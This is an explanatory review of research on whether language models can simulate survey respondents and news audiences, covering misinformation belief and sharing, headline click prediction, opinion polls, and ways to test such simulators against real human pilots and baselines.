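Asking a model to play a worker usually made it less accurate. On that set, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 72% to an average of 58% across the persona prompts. The workers' averaged judgements were right 82% of the time, and the model's should have been about as accurate if it had been reproducing the workers' mistakes. The personas apparently led the model to make errors that the crowd did not.

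The simulated workers also agreed with each other too often. All ten real workers gave the same answer on only 2 of the 120 statements. In the published comparison, ten personas simulated by Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 66, and that answer was wrong on 15 of them.

### Predicting partisan readers

A newer model did much better at simulating how groups of readers rate headlines. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment with 522 people, GPT-5.2 produced nearly the same gap as people between politically friendly and hostile headlines. The table adds the other results. To measure the effect of the AI system's accuracy labels, the researchers used *partial eta squared*, which runs from 0 to 1:

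partial η² = variation due to the label / (variation due to the label + unexplained variation)

| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between friendly and hostile headlines, in points out of 10 | 0.499 | 0.431 | 0.181 | about 0 |
| Effect of accuracy labels | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.168 |
| Difference in label effect between political groups | 0.002 | negligible | 0.008 | 0.011 |
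| Correlation with people's changes in rating | | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

For the last row, Hoq and Weninger divided the data into 63 combinations of headline, political group and label. For each combination, they compared how far the label moved people's average rating with how far it moved the model's. Even Llama reproduced the broad pattern, and Gemma did almost as well as GPT-5.2. The models differed far more in the size of the effects.

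Llama's simulated readers ignored the politics of a headline and responded far too strongly to the labels. With two groups of equal size, an eta squared of 0.003 means the labels moved people's average rating by about a tenth of a standard deviation, while Llama's 0.168 means a shift of about nine tenths. Part of this difference may arise because simulated people tend to answer too much alike, and less unexplained variation makes eta squared larger.

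GPT-5.2 exaggerated how much lower people rated friendly and hostile headlines than neutral ones. People rated friendly headlines 0.70 points below neutral and hostile ones 1.20 points below, while GPT-5.2 put them 0.97 and 1.40 points below. Because it exaggerated both differences by similar amounts, the gap between its friendly and hostile ratings was nearly right. Hoq and Weninger did not test whether the models predicted individual readers' responses, and they used only one form of prompt.

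The strongest model fit best, as the knowledge view predicts. But the three models differ in size, age and developer, so it is unclear which difference mattered, and Hoq and Weninger did not score the models on whether the headlines were true. GPT-5.2 may have overestimated belief in true headlines and underestimated belief in false ones while still predicting the partisan gap correctly.

### The missing test

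No study seems to have tested the same current models on both judging whether headlines are true and predicting how people will rate them. La Barbera and colleagues tested models on both tasks, but they used political statements and models that were small even by 2025 standards. GPT-5.2 predicted partisan readers well, but without such a test nobody can say whether its knowledge of the news helped or hindered it.

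Much of the human data already exists. Pfänder and Altay combined experiments in which people rated more than 2,000 news items that fact-checkers or researchers had established as true or false. The most informative items would be true headlines that most people doubt and false ones that most people believe, because on the rest, a model that can only tell true headlines from false ones will also predict the majority's judgement correctly.

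A researcher could also compare false headlines that a model recognizes as false with equally believable ones that are too recent for it to know about. If knowledge interferes, the model should underestimate people's belief in the headlines it recognizes more than their belief in the recent ones. If it makes the same error on both, its knowledge of the particular facts is probably not the cause.

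### Believing a claim and passing it on

People's willingness to share a claim depends on more than whether they believe it, so sharing needs a separate prediction. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) used three surveys about claims that researchers had classed as misinformation. The surveys covered health (486 Americans), climate change (377 Americans) and the politics of the Covid-19 pandemic (708 South Koreans).

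In the climate survey, 59% of people believed a claim that the Paris climate treaty hurts the United States and is useless for the environment, while 40% believed a claim that growing polar bear numbers prove global warming is exaggerated. Yet about 24% were willing to share each claim. A model that predicted sharing from belief would predict much more sharing of the treaty claim than of the polar bear claim.

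People also share things they think are false. Choi and colleagues cite research in which participants shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate. People may do so to amuse their friends or show which side they are on.

The researchers gave several models, including GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3, a profile of each real participant. Each profile listed demographics, attitudes such as trust in science, and facts about the person's social network, such as how many people they talked to and how well those people knew each other. The models then predicted how strongly the person believed each claim and how willing they were to share it. The table shows the rank correlation between belief and sharing, with the simulated answers averaged over all the models.

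| Survey | People | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The models treated sharing as almost the same thing as believing. The researchers asked about belief and sharing in separate prompts, so the models can't have copied their earlier answers. Changing the order of the profile or summarizing parts of it made little difference.

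Averaging many models' answers probably exaggerates the contrast with people. It partly cancels out random errors, which strengthens any correlation between the averages. Each human participant answered only once, so the human answers still contain all their noise. A single model's answers might show a weaker link between belief and sharing, although random noise alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 0.42 and 0.96.

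Simulated people were also much too predictable. Choi and colleagues fitted a linear statistical model that predicted each answer from the profile. It explained 4% to 23% of the variation in real people's answers, but 58% to 87% in simulated ones. When the researchers left the social network out, the statistical model became clearly worse at predicting real people but predicted simulated people about as well as before, because the network had almost no effect on the language models' answers.

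The profiles contain limited information, so no method could predict each person's answers perfectly. For a fairer test of the language models, the table uses the same results to compare their averaged predictions with those of the statistical model, which had the advantage of learning from other participants' real answers. The last column is the square root of the share of variation that the statistical model explained, which is roughly the correlation between its predictions and people's answers.

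| Survey | Prediction | Language models | Statistical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Belief | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Health | Sharing | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Climate change | Belief | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Climate change | Sharing | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Pandemic politics | Belief | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Pandemic politics | Sharing | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The two columns use different kinds of correlation, so small differences between them mean little. The language models came close to the statistical model on belief in health and climate claims, even though they had not seen any participant's answers. They fell well short of it on sharing in all three surveys. GPT-5.1 on its own reached a correlation of 0.43 for belief in the Korean political claims, well above the models' average.

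This suggests that the language models had learned a fair amount about who believes false claims and much less about who shares them. Their written reasoning is consistent with this, since it often mentioned trust in science and political leaning but seldom the person's social network. A search of one open model's training text also found passages that linked misinformation to trust in science, social media use and health literacy. Choi and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. If they are right, the models learned the best-known findings about misinformation and applied them too rigidly. That error would come more from gaps in what the models learned about people than from having learned that the claims are false.

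A model can predict well who believes a claim but poorly how many people do. GPT-5.1 was the best of the models at ranking Koreans by their belief in political claims. On the health claims, however, its simulated answers would have to move more than twice as far along the scale as Grok 4.1 Fast's to match the distribution of people's real answers. No model or prompt was consistently best across the surveys.

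### Choosing the headline that gets the most clicks

Clicks depend even less on whether people think a story is true. Pfänder and Altay note that false news tends to be more surprising, more sensational and funnier than true news, and that these features attract attention but make stories less credible. For example, many people might click on a story that astronomers have found a second moon, even if few believe it.

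Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, tested predictions of clicks against data from the website Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded how often they clicked. Headlines for the same story can differ in appeal even if all are accurate, so knowing the facts doesn't directly help a model predict which one will get more clicks.

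The study uses 190 tests in which one headline clearly beat all the others. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated how likely a reader was to click on each headline, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, each model gave three ratings as each of ten personas based on the American social media audience of the time. In the other, it gave 30 ratings as a generic reader. For each version, Maiorano averaged each headline's 30 ratings and checked whether the headline with the highest average had received the most clicks.

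| Model and method | Found the top headline | Rank correlation | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, ten personas | 42.0% | 0.09 | 47% |
| GPT-4.1, generic reader | 61.7% | 0.35 | 65% |
| Gemini, ten personas | 39.1% | 0.08 | 46% |
| Gemini, generic reader | 54.8% | 0.34 | 59% |

The rank correlation here is *Kendall's tau*. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of headlines the model orders correctly, minus the number it orders wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. GPT-4.1's score of 0.35 as a generic reader means it ordered about 67% of pairs correctly. With the personas, it ordered about 54% correctly, barely better than chance. The last column shows where the chosen headline's click rate fell between those of the worst and best headlines.

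Adding personas made both models worse at predicting a real audience. In a larger set of Upworthy tests with Gemini, Maiorano tried six ways of combining the personas' ratings, but none predicted as well as the generic reader. The models may have learned what makes a headline attractive in general, but used that knowledge less when asked to respond as a specific person, such as a young man from a city. Or the personas may have been a poor match for Upworthy's visitors. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

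The result also comes only from tests with a clear winner, which Maiorano selected and which were a minority of Upworthy's tests. For about half a year, Upworthy may not have assigned visitors to headlines properly at random. Without the tests from that period, the generic reader still found the top headline more often, by 11 percentage points for Gemini and 22 for GPT-4.1, but its advantage in rank correlation for Gemini was no longer clearly different from zero. Upworthy's editors could also stop a test once they liked the results, which makes some of the winners less certain. The prompt described someone browsing social media in 2014, but the clicks came from visitors to Upworthy's own site, who also saw a picture. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026.

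On Reddit, the personas did better than the generic reader, picking the title with the highest share of upvotes 40% of the time, compared with 30%. Maiorano collected these results by a different method and warns against attributing the reversal to the website. Upvotes also show whether readers approve of a post, not how many people opened it. Maiorano has a commercial interest in tools that simulate audiences, though the main finding does not favour the persona panels that such tools could use.

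## Do simulated survey respondents fail more where a question has a right answer?

Every news headline makes a factual claim, but most survey questions do not. A pollster might ask for an opinion, such as whether taxes are too high, which has no right answer. Other questions test knowledge, such as which party controls parliament, or ask about belief in a false or contested claim, such as that the government secretly helped terrorists. If right answers make people hard to simulate, models should do well on the opinion question and badly on the other two.

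The three views make different predictions for each kind of question.

| | Knowledge helps | Knowledge gets in the way | Training and format matter more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinions | Models that know more predict better | Knowledge does little harm | Errors depend on how the researcher asks, and on which opinions developers discourage |
| Knowledge questions | The model also knows what people don't know | Simulated people get too many answers right | Simulated people get too many right until the researcher changes the method |
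| False beliefs | The model knows how common the belief is | The model predicts too little belief | The model underestimates any view that developers discourage, true or false |

### The first silicon samples and their critics

According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Lisa Argyle and co-authors coined the term "silicon sampling" in 2023. They gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real people's demographics, and its answers matched the distribution of opinions in the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. In their hardest test, they gave the model 11 of a person's answers and had it supply a twelfth, but they still compared whole groups and did not check each individual prediction.

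By 2024, critics had found that simulated answers varied much less than people's. They also objected that a simulated sample could have the right average but misrepresent how opinions differ by age, race or party. And the same prompt could produce different results after a company updated its model, so other researchers might not be able to repeat a study.

### How many respondents a model is worth

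Newer models do better, though a small poll can still match them. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured accuracy in units of real people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error is the same as that of a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

G is the model's squared error and V measures how much one person's answer varies, both averaged over the questions. For a single question, V is Σ θ(1 − θ), where θ is the share of people who choose each answer. If people split 60 to 40, V is 0.48. On such a question, a sample of 100 people typically misses each share by about 5 percentage points, and a sample of 23 by about 10.

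The researchers asked 16 models to estimate percentages for 961 questions from seven older survey programmes. They also used 250 questions from polls taken in October and November 2026, after all the models had finished training. The table shows the results for four of the models and for a guess that gives every answer the same share.

| | Older surveys | New polls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 | 49 |
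| GPT-6 Astra | 21 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8 | 11 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 5 |

Stronger models did better on both sets, and the models ranked in almost the same order on each. That fits the view that knowledge helps, although the models also differ in general ability. Some of the knowledge may be memory of published results. On 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American survey, Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents. Memory can't explain its success on the new polls. The figures for those polls are higher partly because most of them covered the United States and Western Europe, where every model did better.

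Accuracy also varied greatly between questions. Fable 5.2 was more accurate than a sample of 23 respondents would be on three quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its squared error. Bang and colleagues break their results down by survey programme, country and group, so it is unclear whether the worst questions tended to have right answers.

### Some opinions are much harder to predict than others

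Ku and colleagues tested whether a model can predict a person's answers on some topics from that person's answers on others, which they call cross-survey transfer. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan, taken after the January 2024 elections. Three open models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from five demographic facts, the person's answers to 28 other questions, and the national distribution of answers to the 14.

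The best of the three models, Qwen3.5 27B, predicted 52.1% of answers exactly, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method, reached 58.3% after training on about 960 other participants' answers. The table compares the random forest with the average of the language models on some topics.

| Question | Language models | Random forest |
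| --- | --- | --- |
| Which party would do most for welfare? | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| Did the government handle Covid-19 well? | 62.7% | 65.8% |
| Are relations with China getting better or worse? | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| How will the economy do next year? | 44.4% | 51.6% |
| How much do you like the Democratic Progressive Party? | 29.5% | 40.8% |
| Should Taiwan be independent or unify with China? | 23.3% | 56.1% |

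None of these questions had a right answer that a respondent could look up, yet the models' accuracy ranged from 23% to 67%. Ku and colleagues attribute much of the variation to party loyalty. Party supporters usually say their own party has the best welfare policy, but their loyalty is less useful for predicting how they expect the economy to do. The last two questions were also harder to get exactly right because they used a scale from 0 to 10.

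The scale can't fully explain the language models' errors on the independence question, because the random forest got more than twice as many answers right on the same scale. It was trained on the answers of other Taiwanese people, including those with similar views. The language models had a national distribution and their general knowledge of Taiwan, which evidently weren't enough to work out how attitudes there are related.

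A second test also found differences by topic. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, which surveyed about 60,000 American adults. The older model GPT-4o mini seemed to predict answers about abortion and attitudes to race and gender better than average. The researchers inferred this indirectly from statistical features of the questions' wording.

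### Groups and the spread of their answers

A model that estimates national opinion fairly well can be much less accurate about the groups within it. In an early test by the polling company Verasight, simulated responses missed Donald Trump's approval rating by about four points overall but missed subgroup figures by more than ten on average, according to its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*. Morris and colleagues, also writing for Verasight, report a similar overall error but errors of up to 30 points for small subgroups.

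Hu and colleagues compared five leading models' SimBench scores for a whole population with their scores for a group answering the same question. The score S fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and by 5.0 for political groups, but by only 1.2 for men and women. The researchers had picked questions on which groups differ most, so the loss of accuracy on a typical question is probably smaller.

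Several sources report that models simulate some political groups less accurately than others. Pew Research Center, which surveys real people, concludes from its own tests and others' that AI estimates reduce groups to stereotypes and represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Gong and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o mini's predictions of the average answer, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 6.5 points further off for very conservative people than for moderates, but only 1.3 points further off for very liberal people.

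*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports mixed results from a preregistered test, in which the researchers published their plan before they had the human answers. Simulated respondents predicted which of 22 candidate questions would get higher average answers, with a rank correlation of 0.71. They also predicted group differences for three of the four traits tested, but not for ideology. In a pilot, they predicted the direction of the ideological difference correctly on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. One possible reason is that ideology hardly affected the answers to those questions, and the direction of a tiny difference is hard to predict.

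The models may contain more information about groups than these results suggest. Bang and colleagues asked models to predict the answers of 20 groups, defined by traits such as age, party and 2024 vote. On its own, Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a survey of 27 group members. With the real national result in the prompt, it was as accurate as a survey of 163. Using the national result as the estimate for every group was only as accurate as a survey of 15, so most of the improvement came from the model's information about how groups differ. Its errors for a group and for the whole country tended to be in the same direction, and the real national figure allowed it to correct both.

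Simulated respondents still tend to agree with each other too much, but how much depends heavily on the method. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer each question 20 times as a member of a group, and separately asked it what percentage of the group would give each answer. The individual answers varied far too little. The estimated percentages were slightly too spread out, but this error was about a tenth as large. They were also closer to people's answers overall in 77% of cases.

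In the Taiwanese survey, the language models' answers had 67% to 85% of the spread of the real answers, and the random forest's had 72%. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from the task itself, because predicting the most likely answer for each person misses many of the unusual ones. The language models also had an advantage here, because their prompts contained the real national distributions.

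So opinion questions can produce large errors of every kind. A researcher who finds a large error on a factual question can't assume it happened because the question has a right answer.

### Questions that test what people know

SimBench includes two sets of questions with right answers. One is a general-knowledge test that 19,218 volunteers took online. For example, they answered yes or no to whether Emily Dickinson is a famous poet. The other set comes from a study of the wisdom of crowds, in which 722 American online workers answered 114 questions. For one question, they had to find the pair of words related in the same way as "letter" and "word", and the options included "page" and "book".

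Hu and colleagues compared the datasets using a regression on almost 208,000 individual predictions, adjusting for which model made each prediction and how divided people were. The table shows how much larger or smaller the total variation distance between predictions and people was on each dataset than on Afrobarometer, a survey of African opinion. Negative numbers mean smaller errors.

| Questions | Right answer? | Difference in error |
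| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality questionnaire | No | −0.122 |
| General knowledge | Yes | −0.112 |
| American opinions | No | −0.108 |
| Conspiracy theories | Yes, though some people dispute it | −0.024 |
| Wisdom of crowds | Yes | −0.022 |
| Ratings of jokes | No | +0.110 |

The errors in this table are not consistently larger for questions with right answers. The error on general knowledge was about the same as on American opinions, and the largest error was on jokes, where no answer is correct. The comparison is rough because the figures average strong and weak models and the datasets offer different numbers of answers. A question with only two answers leaves fewer ways to get the distribution wrong.

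The general-knowledge result may also be little help in understanding people's mistakes. If most volunteers know that Dickinson was a poet, a model that gives the right answer will predict their answers well without any information about them. As with headlines, only questions that many people get wrong can distinguish a model that is factually accurate from one that can predict what people think.

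In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) used harder questions. They wrote 180 questions about 30 research papers to measure how much people learn from science news. Thirty undergraduates in science and technology subjects answered them before and after reading an article, an abstract or a social media post. Each question had an "I do not know" option.

The students got 35.2% of the answers right, and a language model answering as itself got 91.6%. When told to answer as a student with a particular persona, the model still got 90.2%. This is another case of hyper-accuracy, as the second view predicts.

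The researchers then changed how the simulated reader worked:

1. They based five personas on how the real students had behaved, including how much they knew and how often they said they didn't know.
2. After "reading", the model wrote a short note of what the person would remember, and answered from the note without seeing the text again.
3. The model gave a probability for every option, including "I do not know", and the program drew one answer at random from those probabilities.
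4. The researchers adjusted the settings until the shares of correct, incorrect and "don't know" answers were close to the students'.

Without being told to give wrong answers, this version got 39.1% right, close to the students' 35.2%. The third step, which let the model express uncertainty, improved the results most. The underlying model still had the scientific knowledge, so the experiment supports the third view, that the method matters more than the knowledge.

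However, the simulated students still knew too much before reading, when they had to rely on background knowledge. For a typical question, the share of correct answers was off by 15 points, compared with 10 after a news article and 6 after an abstract. The simulation also matched the real students less closely on individual questions than overall. The fourth step used the real students' answers, which a pollster who wanted to avoid interviewing people would not have.

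Models can underestimate "don't know" answers in ordinary polls too. Bang and colleagues found that three small open models gave too little probability to answers such as "don't know" and "refused", and too much to the answers they rated most likely. Each model's predictions were worth the answers of fewer than four real respondents. After the researchers corrected both errors with two numbers estimated from other surveys, each was worth six or seven. Underestimating "don't know" would do the most damage on knowledge questions, where it is often a popular answer.

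A simulated respondent can also know too little. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) compares people with a very small Qwen3 model further trained on text. On 12 questions from a published general-knowledge test, the model got 81% right and people got 63%. On 24 new, unpublished questions, people outscored the model, getting 65% right. One likely reason is that the model had seen the published questions, or very similar text, during training. If so, a simulator could make the public look too well informed on familiar questions and too ignorant on new ones in the same survey.

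Pollsters would learn more from a test on the knowledge questions they ask, such as who leads the opposition or whether unemployment has risen. There is very little evidence on these. Gong and colleagues removed factual questions from their set because they wanted to study opinions. The closest result comes from Verasight's 2026 simulation, which had a large error on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Even detailed knowledge of the news doesn't directly show a model which events people have heard about.

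### Conspiracy theories, manipulation and jokes

On SimBench's questions about conspiracy theories, the best models often did worse than a uniform guess. The data come from 26,416 people in 20 countries, who judged nine statements. One was that the US government knowingly helped to make the attacks of 11 September 2001 happen. People could answer "definitely true", "probably true", "probably false", "definitely false" or "don't know".

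The models may have failed because they knew the claims were false or, as Hu and colleagues suspect but did not test, because developers train them not to express such views. If knowledge caused the failure, models should also fail on harmless false claims, whereas if training did, they should also fail on objectionable attitudes that are neither true nor false.

| | Developers probably discourage it | Developers have little reason to discourage it |
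| --- | --- | --- |
| Has a right answer | Conspiracy theories: poor | General knowledge: fairly good |
| Has no right answer | Manipulative attitudes: poor | Political opinions: fairly good; jokes: poor |

The manipulative attitudes come from a questionnaire on Machiavellianism, which 73,489 people took online. One statement is that you should never tell anyone your real reason for doing something unless it is useful. This has no factually right answer, so knowing the truth can't explain why the models failed to predict how many people agree. On the general-knowledge test, models knew the right answers but still predicted people's responses with fairly small errors. Both results favour the training explanation.

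Jokes fit neither explanation well. Whether a joke is funny isn't a fact. Some of the 136 jokes might offend people, but developers have no obvious reason to suppress opinions about most of them. The raters were visitors to a joke website, and the prompt included almost no information about them. The models may not have known what these visitors found funny, which would be a lack of knowledge about people.

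GPT-4.1's high score on the right-wing authoritarianism questionnaire is some evidence against the training explanation, because developers would presumably discourage many of those views too. The questionnaire has only 22 statements, so the result could be a fluke of this model and these questions.

Ku and colleagues came closer to a direct test by altering the three models in the Taiwanese study to remove their tendency to refuse requests, a technique called *abliteration*. If safety training had been keeping the models from expressing people's real views, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell by 6.1 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and by about 2 for Google's Gemma 3, and hardly changed for Qwen3.5. On independence, the most sensitive topic, gpt-oss-120b got worse and Gemma 3 got better. These results count against a simple version of the training explanation, but the survey had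 no questions about conspiracy theories. Removing refusals also doesn't undo everything a model learned about which views to avoid.

Part of the failure may come from the scoring, because the same error lowers S more on questions where a uniform guess does well. In the regression, the average error was slightly smaller on conspiracy theories than on African opinions. The models may therefore have been only moderately wrong about conspiracy theories, where the uniform guess happened to do well.

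Nine statements are unlikely to be enough to separate these explanations. Comparing base and tuned versions of the same models on those statements would be a start, since both versions have learned much the same facts. A larger set would need to include harmless myths, such as the chewing gum story, and political conspiracy theories that just as many people believe. If models underestimated belief in both by the same amount, knowledge of the truth would be the more likely cause.

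On present evidence, whether a question has a right answer is by itself a poor predictor of failure. The clearest failures on questions with right answers occurred when a well-informed model answered in character and most people, like the science students, couldn't answer the question. It is unknown whether the best models of late 2026 would make the same mistake if a pollster asked them for percentages, because the largest test of those models did not report knowledge questions and false beliefs separately from opinions.

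## How to test a simulator before relying on it

A veracity score can't certify a simulator, because the score is the same whichever people the simulator stands in for. Imagine that 55 percent of the public believe the chewing gum headline but only 5 percent of doctors do. A fact-checker's correct answer is "false" in both cases. A simulator has to give a different figure for each group, and testing what it knows about gum can't show whether either figure is right. The tester has to compare its predictions with real answers from both groups, which takes five steps:

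1. Name the human target, meaning which people, at what time, answering which question, and what the researcher wants to learn from the answers.
2. Collect a small *pilot*, a set of real answers from a sample of those people.
3. Choose a metric that fits the intended use.
4. Set simple baselines that the simulator has to beat.
5. Test the simulator on questions that nobody used to build or adjust it.

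The order matters because a researcher who picks the metric after seeing the results can often find one on which the simulator does well.

### Three kinds of fidelity

The right metric depends on which aspect of people's answers the simulator needs to reproduce. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, a study of survey simulators from June 2026, distinguish three kinds of fidelity:

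- *Marginal fidelity* means that the simulated answers have the same overall distribution as people's.
- *Structural fidelity* means that the relations between variables match, such as how belief varies with age.
- *Individual fidelity* means that each simulated person's answers match those of the real person.

A simulator can have one kind without the others. In the table, six fictional readers say whether they believe the gum headline, and three simulators predict their answers.

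| Reader | Age | Real answer | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Under 40 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Under 40 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Carl | Under 40 | No | No | No | No |
| Dina | 40 or over | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ed | 40 or over | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fay | 40 or over | No | No | Yes | No |

Half of the six real readers believe the headline, and belief is more common among the older ones. Simulator 1 gets the overall share right but wrongly predicts more belief among the younger readers. Simulator 2 gets both the share and the age difference right but predicts only two of the six people correctly. Simulator 3 gets the age difference right (one reader in three) and predicts four people correctly, but its overall share is 17 percent instead of 50. A pollster could use Simulator 2, but a company that wants to target particular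 customers could not.

### What a pilot of 74 people recovered

Choi and colleagues used a survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 36 claims about Covid-19, half of them true. They used 74 people (5%) as a pilot and predicted the answers of the other 1,392 from profiles covering demographics, thinking style and sources of information. They also calculated how well each person distinguished the true claims from the false ones.

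For structural fidelity, the researchers correlated discernment with 12 traits, such as age and faith in intuition, once for real people and once for simulated ones. They compared the two sets of correlations using *Lin's concordance*:

ρ = 2 × Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

Here x stands for the human correlations and y for the simulated ones. The score is 1 only if every pair is equal, so a simulator that gets the directions right but exaggerates the strengths scores below 1. The measure of marginal fidelity is how far the simulated discernment scores would have to move, on average, to match the real distribution. The measure of individual fidelity is the correlation between people's predicted and real discernment.

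| Method | Structural (higher is better) | Marginal (lower is better) | Individual (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt with all claims together | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims together, plus five pilot respondents as examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, plus five examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Model trained on the pilot, writing its answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
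| Model trained on the pilot, with an added classifier to pick the answer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The best method was a small Qwen3 model with an added classifier, but it was clearly ahead only on marginal fidelity. On the other two measures, its 95% intervals overlap those of the prompt that presented one claim at a time and used no pilot data. The pilot data therefore helped most with matching the overall distribution. The best individual correlation, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people.

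The same model's structural score was 0.85 overall, but only 0.40 for conservatives and 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69. If the pilot mirrored the other respondents, it included only about 11 conservatives, which may be too few to learn from. The score for conservatives is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.65. Because the test included only 215 conservatives, the human correlations are very noisy, so even an excellent simulator would score below 1.

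A researcher can also use the pilot to correct a simulator's averages without retraining it:

corrected average = pilot's real average + λ × (simulated average for everyone else − simulated average for the pilot)

The weight λ depends on how well the simulated answers tracked the real ones within the pilot. People's average rating of the false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. The prompt that listed all the claims together gave a prediction of 1.77, which the correction raised to 2.12. But the correction also raised another prompt's nearly perfect prediction from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected predictions for all four prompts were 2.11 or 2.12, which suggests that they came mostly from the pilot answers. The method doesn't work for a model trained on the pilot, because the model may have memorized the answers that the correction relies on.

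*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical corrections of this general kind for research meant to confirm a hypothesis. Under stated assumptions, these corrections keep the model's errors from biasing the result. Evidence that a simulator resembled people in an earlier study doesn't guarantee this for a new study, but it may be enough for exploratory work, such as choosing which of several designs to try on real participants.

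### Baselines that a simulator should beat

The first baseline is the pilot. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for new polls were as accurate as a poll of 49 people, so a random pilot of 74 would on average be more accurate on any question it included. A simulator is therefore most useful for questions that the pilot left out, and the researcher should test it on those. Choi and colleagues tested their trained model on new people but not on new claims, so their results don't show how well it would predict belief in a new claim.

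A second baseline ignores the links between a person's answers. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, had six models answer 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They matched each real respondent with the simulated respondent whose full set of answers was most similar, and measured the gap between the two. They then compared the 95th percentile of these gaps with the 95th percentile of the gaps between real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would.

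On the World Values Survey, the six models' ratios ranged from 1.20 to 1.28. A program that drew each answer separately from the real response distribution, ignoring the tendency of religious people to give related answers on different questions, scored 1.16. A statistical model that also included correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04. These baselines had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were compared with. Stronger models and more reasoning brought some results close to or below the first baseline's, but none beat the second.

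Researchers who use personas also need to test the same model without them. Maiorano's study included a baseline of this kind, the generic reader that predicted Upworthy clicks better than ten personas. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad apply the idea more widely in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, an audit from November 2026. They wrote persona prompts from the profiles of real people who had rated photographs and paintings, then had Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model that accepts images, rate the same pictures. For each way the simulated viewers might seem realistic, they tested a simpler explanation.

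| Apparent success | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicts a picture's average rating | Same model without personas, calibrated the same way | No personas did better on both sets of photographs, personas on paintings |
| Predicts differences between groups | Other raters from the same groups, with each pair of groups' constant difference removed | Agreement on interest in art fell from 0.23 to 0.03 |
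| Writes comments that fit the persona | The same viewers' ratings | Comments revealed the viewer's traits even where the ratings reversed the real group difference |
| Gives useful advice for editing a picture | One fixed instruction | No detectable gain, at a cost of 110 extra model calls per picture |

Calibration here means learning a rule that converts the model's scores into human ratings. The researchers fitted the rule on half the pictures and tested it on the other half. It reduced the simulated viewers' error by 42% to 66%, while adding or removing the personas changed the error by about 10% or less. Without calibration, the simulated viewers were less accurate than guessing the average rating every time.

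The result for group differences is weaker evidence against the simulator than it seems. People with a strong interest in art tended to rate all paintings higher. Once the researchers removed this constant difference, two halves of the human raters did not agree with each other either, so there was little left for a simulator to predict. The audit also covers a single old model, set to always give its most likely answer, which often made all the personas agree. Its comparisons are more likely than its numbers to apply elsewhere. The painting result is hard to interpret because the two prompts differed in more than the personas.

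### Matching averages does not establish an effect

Many researchers want to know how much a message will change people's answers. This *treatment effect* is the average answer of people who saw the message minus the average answer of people who did not. The error in a simulated effect is therefore the difference between two errors:

error in the effect = error with the message − error without it

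Suppose 55% of readers believe the gum story when they see no correction and 45% believe it when they see one, so the correction lowers belief by 10 points. One simulator predicts 52% and 50%. Neither figure is more than 5 points off, but the predicted drop is only 2 points. Another simulator predicts 75% and 65%. Both figures are 20 points too high, so the errors cancel out and the predicted drop is exactly right.

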